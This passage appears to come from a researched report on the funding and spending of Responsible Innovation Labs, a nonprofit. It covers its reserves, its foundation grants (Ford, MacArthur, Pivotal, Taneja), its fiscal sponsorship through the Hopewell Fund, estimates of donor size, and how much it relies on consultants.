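In 2024, RIL spent $1,136,191, or about $94,700 a month. It finished the year with $1,561,297, enough to cover a little over sixteen months of spending at that rate without new donations.

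In 2022 RIL more than doubled its spending while its income fell by over 40%, and at the end of the year it had enough money left for about five weeks. This was also the year of the charter and the founders' summit, and RIL had just signed up some of the best-known venture firms in the country.

The measure is crude because it treats all net assets as money RIL can spend at any time, when donors sometimes restrict a grant to one project or to a later year. RIL reported no restricted funds at the end of 2022, according to Intellispect, or at the end of 2023 and 2024, according to Siviq. The zero for 2024 may be a little too low, because the Ford Foundation intended its grant that year to run until February 2025, and no outside accountant checked how RIL had classified it. A donor can also give unrestricted money and expect it to last several years, which wouldn't show up in these figures.

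The measure also leaves out upcoming grants. RIL's first Ford grant started in February 2023, so RIL may have been in less danger at the end of 2022 than the five-week figure suggests. The measure is also based on flat spending, but RIL's spending rose by more than a third in 2024.

RIL reported that all its assets at the end of 2024 were cash that earned no interest. This is slightly surprising because it had published a guide to managing startups' cash, but it wouldn't have missed out on much interest if its biggest grant arrived late in the year.

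### The Ford Foundation and the Hopewell Fund

The Ford Foundation has approved four grants for RIL's work, worth $1.5 million in total. The first is titled *Core support for Responsible Innovation Labs*, and the other three are each titled *General support to advance responsible innovation*. General support is money that RIL can spend on any part of its work.

| Approved | Recipient | Amount | Period | Average per month |
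|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Hopewell Fund, for RIL | $250,000 | February to October 2023 | $27,800 |
| August 2023 | RIL | $250,000 | August 2023 to January 2024 | $41,700 |
| March 2024 | RIL | $500,000 | March 2024 to February 2025 | $41,700 |
| March 2025 | RIL | $500,000 | March 2025 to December 2026 | $22,700 |

The Ford Foundation's March 2024 grant was twice the size of the previous one but covered twelve months instead of six, so the monthly rate stayed the same. Its latest grant is for the same amount spread over 22 months, which cuts the monthly rate by almost half.

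The Hopewell Fund acted as a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that receives and administers grants for another project or organisation. Hopewell was Ford's legal grantee in March 2023, so it was responsible for using the money as agreed. A sponsor can pass the money on or pay the project's bills itself, and it usually keeps a fee. It is unclear which Hopewell did, or why RIL needed a sponsor when it was already filing its own tax returns. RIL may not yet have passed Ford's checks on new grantees, which would be consistent with Ford starting to pay it directly five months later.

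Hopewell attracts political attention because the consulting firm Arabella Advisors used to manage it, along with other large funds that support left-of-centre causes. *Melinda French Gates and her Pivotal philanthropies*, an article by the conservative think tank Capital Research Center, describes Arabella as recently defunct and Hopewell as a part-owner and client of its successor, Sunflower Services. The think tank also runs InfluenceWatch, whose entry on RIL mentions the Arabella connection. Readers can infer very little about RIL from this connection, since a fiscal sponsor handles money for many unrelated projects.

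These grants may not match the income RIL recorded in a given year. Ford's two grants in 2023 and one from the MacArthur Foundation total $900,000, close to the $979,856 in contributions that RIL reported for 2023. But Hopewell may have spent its share without passing it through RIL's accounts, and MacArthur's grant covered two years. RIL's only asset at the end of 2023 was cash, with no unpaid grants on its books, so either MacArthur had already paid in full or RIL counted part of the grant in 2024.

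### Finding the other donors

A charity must report its large donors to the tax authority in an attachment called Schedule B, but the law lets it leave their names and addresses out of the public copy. The amounts are normally public unless they would identify a donor, so a copy requested from RIL might contain a little more information than the electronic version.

Private foundations have to list their grants in their own public tax returns, so a researcher can search those returns for gifts to RIL. This doesn't work for companies, which don't have to publish their donations. It also doesn't work for donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity from which a donor recommends grants, because the charity reports the grant but not whose account it came from.

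The MacArthur Foundation's database lists a two-year, $400,000 grant to RIL in 2023 for general operating support. The foundation cited the AI commitments and protocol as an example of RIL's work.

RIL's largest known donor is almost certainly the Pivotal Philanthropies Foundation, which Melinda French Gates directs. Impala, a data service for fundraisers, lists Pivotal, Ford and the Taneja Family Foundation as RIL's funders in 2024, and puts the largest grant that year above $1 million. Ford gave $500,000 and the Taneja foundation gave $250,000, so the largest grant would be Pivotal's. Its exact size is unclear, but it was probably no more than $1.5 million, because Granted AI, a similar service, lists Pivotal's 2024 grants from the largest down to that amount and RIL isn't among them.

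RIL's tax return makes a somewhat tighter estimate possible. To avoid the stricter rules for private foundations, a charity like RIL generally has to show that at least a third of its support comes from the public. For this test, gifts from any one private donor count as public support only up to 2% of the charity's total support over the period, which in RIL's case was about $89,000. Here is the arithmetic:

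- RIL reported $2,443,491 in gifts above that cap from 2021 to 2024.
- Ford's two direct grants in that period, MacArthur's grant and the Taneja foundation's grant account for about $1.13 million of this, assuming RIL had recorded all of them by the end of 2024.
- That leaves about $1.31 million. If all of it came from Pivotal, then Pivotal gave about $1.4 million, including the part under the cap.

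Any other large donor would lower that number, so Pivotal probably gave between $1 million and $1.4 million, or 40% to 56% of RIL's 2024 income. RIL passed the test, with about 45% of its support counting as public.

RIL had a surplus of $1,354,409 in 2024. Without Pivotal's grant, the result would have been between a small loss and a modest surplus. The grant also supplied most of RIL's sixteen months of reserves. It was a small part of Pivotal's giving that year, which totaled more than $484.6 million, according to the Capital Research Center, much of it to causes that help women and young people. It is unclear what Pivotal wanted from RIL or how long it expected the money to last.

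The gift from Hemant Taneja's family foundation is smaller but more interesting, because he is also one of RIL's three directors. Grantable's *Taneja Family Foundation*, a profile drawn from the foundation's returns, lists $250,000 to RIL in 2024, second only to $500,000 for the Arc Institute. Impala's *Taneja Family Foundation C/O Hemant Taneja Director* gives the same figure for the foundation's total funding of RIL. ProPublica's *Taneja Family Foundation* shows Taneja as the foundation's only listed director since 2019.

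A tenth of RIL's income in 2024 therefore came from a foundation run by Taneja, one of its directors. RIL still classes him as independent, which the tax form allows because its definition disregards donations, however large. The money could give him some influence beyond his vote, but probably not much, since RIL ended the year with six times that amount in reserve. The foundation also can't keep giving this much for long. It had $2.1 million left at the end of 2024, after spending $1.3 million that year, and had received no new contributions since 2021.

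Granted AI lists no grant from the Taneja foundation to RIL in 2022 or 2023. It does list an unrestricted $50,000 grant from the foundation to the Hopewell Fund in 2022. Some of that could have been for RIL, given Hopewell's role a few months later, but this is only a guess because Hopewell has so many projects.

At least one more foundation funds RIL. In December 2024, the Siegel Family Endowment (2024), which funds work on technology's effects on society, announced more than $16.3 million in grants and listed RIL among the recipients. It is unclear how much RIL received.

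There is no public record of a gift from General Catalyst or any other company. When RIL launched, Taneja called the firm "a founding partner" in a post for General Catalyst, which could mean that it gave money, staff time, introductions or just the use of its name. The public-support figures put a rough limit on direct gifts. Once Pivotal's $1 million or more is counted, no other private donor can have given RIL much more than $490,000 directly over the four years, on the same assumption about the known grants. A donor could have given more through a donor-advised fund, because those gifts count as coming from a public charity and the limit doesn't apply to them.

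The biggest gap in RIL's funding record is its earliest money. It raised $967,313 in 2021 and 2022, before any of the grants that name it, and the donors are unknown. General Catalyst and the founders are obvious candidates.

### No income from members

Contributions made up all of RIL's revenue in 2021, 2022 and 2024. In 2023 they made up 99.8%, and the other $1,579 was investment income. RIL reported no programme fees, such as charges for training or consulting, in any of the four years. Members paid no dues from 2022 to 2024. They probably paid none in 2021 either, because RIL had no charter for them to endorse, but ProPublica doesn't separate dues from donations for that year.

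The firms that signed RIL's pledges could easily have paid for it. A yearly fee of $10,000 from each of the fifty or so venture firms behind the AI commitments would have raised about $500,000, as much as Ford's grant in 2024. RIL said in its 2023 return that it would not seek such income until it had settled its business model.

A decent argument against charging startups and investors is that RIL would come to depend on the firms whose behaviour it wants to change, and they could threaten to leave if its standards became demanding. Foundation money leaves it freer to make demands that investors dislike, though RIL has asked little of them so far. But fees would be better evidence than signatures that startups and investors find RIL useful.

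### What the money buys

About half of RIL's spending in 2024 went on its own staff, and most of the rest went to consultants, according to the return that Siviq reproduces.

| Cost in 2024 | Amount | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| Staff pay, benefits and payroll taxes | $588,948 | 51.8% |
| Consultants | $438,629 | 38.6% |
| Travel | $36,575 | 3.2% |
| Legal fees | $19,080 | 1.7% |
| Conferences and meetings | $18,148 | 1.6% |
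| Lobbying | $10,000 | 0.9% |
| Office costs, insurance, accounting, IT and premises | $24,811 | 2.2% |

RIL spent $103,582 on fundraising, all of it staff pay, so the table has no separate row for it. RIL attributed about a fifth of Gaurab Bansal's pay to fundraising, half to management and under a third to programmes. It hired no professional fundraisers. It spent about four cents per dollar raised, which is low, but a few large grants usually cost less to raise than thousands of small gifts.

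RIL attributed 63% of its spending to programmes, 28% to management and 9% to fundraising. It made no grants. It spent only $1,577 on premises, so it probably had little or no office space.

The consultants helped with communications, policy, strategy, and developing products and content, which is much of the work RIL exists to do. They account for nearly 60% of what RIL counted as programme spending. RIL reported that no contractor received more than $100,000, so there must have been at least five. Their names aren't public.

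RIL also spent $261,568, or 42% of its budget, on the same broad category of outside services in 2022. Spending on these services explains where the extra money went in 2024, when staff costs rose by only 9% and all other costs rose by 86%. Relying on consultants was probably sensible for a charity that was still deciding what to offer, because it can drop a consultant more easily than an employee, but much of what the consultants learn leaves with them.

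RIL spent $10,000 on lobbying in 2024, well below its limit of $188,619 but up from nothing in 2022. All of it went on direct lobbying rather than campaigns urging the public to contact legislators. It is unclear which bills or officials the lobbying targeted, though Bansal argued publicly that year that startups had too little say in AI policy.

### Since the end of 2024

RIL's 2025 tax return wasn't in ProPublica's database in January 2026 or on Siviq in June 2026. Ford's $500,000 is the only 2025 income whose amount is known. At the 2024 rate of spending, that money and the $1.56 million RIL had at the start of 2025 would have lasted until about October 2026. So by December 2026 RIL must have raised more money, cut its costs or come close to running out. Ford's grant ends that month, and it is unclear whether Ford will renew it.
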